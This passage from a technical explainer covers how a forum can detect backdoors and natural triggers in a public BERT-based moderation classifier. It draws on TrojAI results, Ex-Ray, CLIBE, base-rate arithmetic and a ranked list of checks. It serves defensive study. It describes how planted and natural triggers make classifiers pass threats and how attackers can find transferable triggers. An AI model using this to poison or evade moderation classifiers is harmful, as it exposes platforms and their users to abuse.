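TrojAI provides weaker evidence on text. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. They found 16 of 240 (7%) in April 2021, 8 of 192 (4%) in May, 7 of 180 (4%) in September and 22 of 216 (10%) in January 2022. The March 2021 figure was 14%, but some of that round's supposedly clean models had backdoors, so the detectors may have been right about them. Reese and colleagues treat these models as candidates for natural triggers but did not confirm a trigger in any text model. In March, half of the candidates were trained on grocery reviews, one of the 11 training datasets. That dataset may contain accidental patterns, or the detectors may work badly on models trained on it.

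The same researchers searched traffic-sign image classifiers for small patches that behaved like planted triggers. They report that no naturally occurring patch worked on more than 80% of images, while planted triggers almost always worked. In text, however, natural triggers had success rates above 94%, and some of the backdoors that Yan and colleagues planted worked on only 78% of texts, so the forum can't tell natural triggers from planted ones by success rate alone.

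### How Ex-Ray separates them in images

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, describe a clean bird classifier with a natural trigger. A small patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made it label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch worked because it contained features of the target class. Ex-Ray therefore checks whether a recovered trigger uses the same features that normally separate the two classes:

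1. Take images of both classes and find the smallest set of neurons in one layer whose values, when swapped between the classes, also swap the labels. Record each neuron's importance, from 0 to 1, in a list M₁.
2. Repeat this with images of the original class and copies of them that contain the recovered trigger. This gives a second list, M₂.
3. Compute the overlap, Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂). If it is above a threshold, treat the trigger as natural.

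Suppose the layer has five neurons and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5/2, or 0.75, which suggests a natural trigger. If M₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2/2, or 0.1, and the trigger looks planted. The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a label by suppressing features of the original class as well as by adding features of the target class.

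In one TrojAI image round, an inversion scanner called ABS flagged 254 of 276 backdoored models and 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding Ex-Ray reduced these counts to 198 and 19. Across all tests, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of false alarms but also up to 30% of correct detections.

Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray only on images. Among the text methods described earlier, the closest equivalent is the penalty for natural triggers in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, which was tested on only ten small models. Ex-Ray's comparison could in principle use the 768 numbers in BERT's summary vector. But any such method may wrongly classify a planted trigger as natural if it is made of ordinary target-class language, such as a friendly phrase in the case of the moderation classifier.

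### Natural triggers are exploitable too

A word that makes the classifier pass most threats is a problem for the forum whether or not someone planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* argues that natural triggers are as exploitable as planted ones, because an attacker needs only the model and a few inputs to find them. The forum's checkpoint is public, so anyone can run DBS on it to look for such a word.

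Keeping the choice of checkpoint secret may not help much either. The same study built natural triggers on three image classifiers and tried them on other classifiers trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. If this also holds for text, an attacker could search any classifier trained on the same public collection of abusive comments for natural triggers and use them against the forum.

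The cause still matters for what the forum does next. If someone planted the trigger, the forum has reason to distrust everything else from that publisher. If the trigger is natural, the publisher may be honest, but other classifiers trained on the same data may share the weakness.

### What an alarm or a pass means

In TrojAI's April 2021 sentiment round, the better detectors caught 84.8% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the clean ones. Suppose 1 in 100 public classifiers has a backdoor. A detector with these error rates, run on 100,000 classifiers, would flag 848 of the 1,000 backdoored models and 7,920 of the 99,000 clean ones. About 10% of the 8,768 flagged models would have a backdoor, as would 152, or about 0.17%, of the 91,232 models that passed.

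| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 91% | 14% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 11, and a pass divides them by about 6. The low figures in the last column are therefore due more to how rare backdoors are in those rows than to the scan. They also depend on the forum's classifier resembling the competition's models and on the attacker not having planned for the detector.

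A scanner that raises fewer false alarms can be more useful even if it misses some backdoors. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored, a model flagged by ABS in the image round above would have a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. With Ex-Ray added, the chance would be 17%.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how common planted backdoors are in public repositories, so the forum can't know which row applies. Zeng and colleagues' scan of 49 Hugging Face models doesn't provide one. CLIBE flagged three of the models, but at its average false positive rate of 3.4%, 49 clean models would produce three or more alarms about a quarter of the time. Even if the one suspicious toxicity classifier did have a planted backdoor, 1 in 49 is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 11%. The sample also left out models with few downloads, and a malicious copy of a popular model might start out as one of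 these.

The forum can still adjust its starting estimate of how likely a model is to have a backdoor. An anonymous upload whose name resembles a well-known model's deserves more suspicion than a file from the original publisher, and the same alarm should leave the forum more confident that the anonymous upload has a backdoor.

### What combining detectors gained

Reese and colleagues tested whether several detectors together do better than one. They fitted a second model to the probabilities from each round's best detectors. This was either a penalized linear regression or a support vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between clean and backdoored models. They fitted both on the test models and scored them on the holdout models. The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) on the test models, then on the holdout models. The single detector is the one that did best on the test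 models.

| Round | Single detector | Linear combination | SVM combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| April 2021 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.24 → 0.34 |
| May 2021 | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| September 2021 | 0.31 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.70 |
| January 2022 | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.61 |

The combinations still beat the individual detectors on the holdout models in March and May, but not in the other three rounds. In September, the SVM did slightly worse than a detector that always outputs 0.5. According to the TrojAI report's discussion, both combinations beat the individual detectors on April's holdout models, but the report's scores show the opposite. Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that tend to make the same mistakes.

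A random forest combining seven detectors from the Purdue and SRI teams did better in April, scoring 0.20 on the holdout models, compared with 0.30 for the best single detector. Forests limited to one team's detectors scored 0.28 and 0.33, so much of the gain came from mixing the two teams' detectors. A forest with only four of the seven detectors scored 0.22. The published analysis covers only one other round, on images, where mixing teams also helped.

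The forum can't copy this directly, because the April forest learned from 480 models with known labels how to weigh the detectors. It can still run two detectors and compare the results. If both had April's error rates and made independent mistakes, two alarms would raise a 1% chance of a backdoor to about 53%. But two inversion methods can find the same natural trigger, in which case the second alarm adds very little evidence, so a second detector that works differently is more useful.

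### Checks in order of cost

Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including provenance checks and filters on incoming data, because no single safeguard is enough. They don't measure how much protection the layers give together. For a two-label classifier based on BERT, a sensible order is:

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and file hash | Minutes, almost no computing | A tampered copy of a known model | Anything the original publisher planted or inherited |
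| Comparison with the public base model | Minutes | Edits to a few weights, such as one word's embedding | Backdoors spread by ordinary fine-tuning, or already in the base |
| Trigger inversion | 3 to 6 minutes on a graphics card | Fixed words and short phrases | Most styles and sentence structures, many long sentences |
| CLIBE | About 6 minutes on a graphics card | Styles, sentence structures, machine-written text | Some syntactic backdoors, and it does not identify the trigger |
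| Input filter | 2 to 101 model runs per post | Some triggers in use, especially rare words | Many triggers that suit the text |

The forum should record the hash of the exact file it scans. If the publisher replaces the file, the scan result does not apply to the new file.

Comparing the classifier with its base model can reveal a backdoor in one word's embedding, which MNTD and linear weight classification can both miss. Fine-tuning sends no gradient to the embedding of a word that never appears in the training texts, so that embedding should stay the same, apart from a slight shrinkage that some training methods apply to every weight. The forum can rank the 30,000 embeddings by how far they have moved from the base model and look for rare strings near the top. It can then test the 300 most suspicious tokens by inserting each into 100 harmful posts, which takes only 30,000 classifications.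 The embeddings of rare words may also have moved in a clean classifier, so movement alone is no reason to reject it. The check won't work if the forum doesn't know which base model the publisher used.

Trigger inversion should first search for strings that make the classifier output "benign", since someone posting threats would want that label. Repeating the search for "harmful" takes only a few more minutes. The forum should try candidate strings at both the beginning and the end of posts.

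CLIBE is a good second method because it doesn't need a fixed trigger. It also found some weaker backdoors. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned training examples from 10% to 1% in toxicity classifiers with a perplexity trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 85%, and CLIBE still caught 80% of the models. When they planted two dynamic backdoors with different target labels in the same news classifier, CLIBE caught 89% to 100% of such models.

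An input filter comes last because the forum has to run it on every post. It is also the only check here that can stop a trigger the scans missed, though it may not stop natural triggers. In the image tests in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, STRIP missed at least 20% of the inputs with one kind of natural patch on 17 of 20 models. The researchers say natural triggers use features the model learned normally, so they blend in with the clean images that STRIP mixes in. ONION uses only the text, so it should remove an out-of-place "tomatoes" whether or not anyone planted it.

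### What to do after an alarm

If the scan recovered a string, the forum should first insert it into a few hundred harmful posts that the search did not use, because a string that works on the few texts used in the search may fail on others. If the string flips the label on few of the new posts, it does not justify rejecting the classifier. If it flips the label on most of them, the classifier has a real weakness.

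The next test is to try the string on a classifier from another publisher, preferably one trained on different data. If the string works there too, it is probably a natural trigger. If it is meaningless and works only on the suspect classifier, that suggests a planted backdoor. Neither result is proof, because two models can share a backdoored base and natural triggers can be specific to one model.

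When a scan flags a classifier but doesn't find a trigger, the result is harder to act on. If rewriting harmful posts in other styles and sentence structures doesn't expose a trigger either, the table of base rates is a reasonable guide, and the classifier is probably clean unless the forum had other reasons to suspect it.

Choosing another model is usually the easiest response. If several classifiers would do the job, the forum loses little by rejecting one that has only a 10% chance of having a backdoor. The replacement needs its own scan, and if the first model's trigger looked natural, the replacement should be trained on different data.

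Retraining is less dependable. Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Training against recovered triggers works better, but mainly for triggers of the same kind. In one image classifier from *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, training against generated patches cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two points. Triggers that covered half the image with part of another picture still worked every time.

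If the forum has enough labelled posts, it can discard the publisher's version and fine-tune the public base model itself. This removes anything the publisher added, but not a backdoor in the base model or natural triggers in the forum's own data. The forum should still scan the new model, because another trigger may work even if the old one fails.
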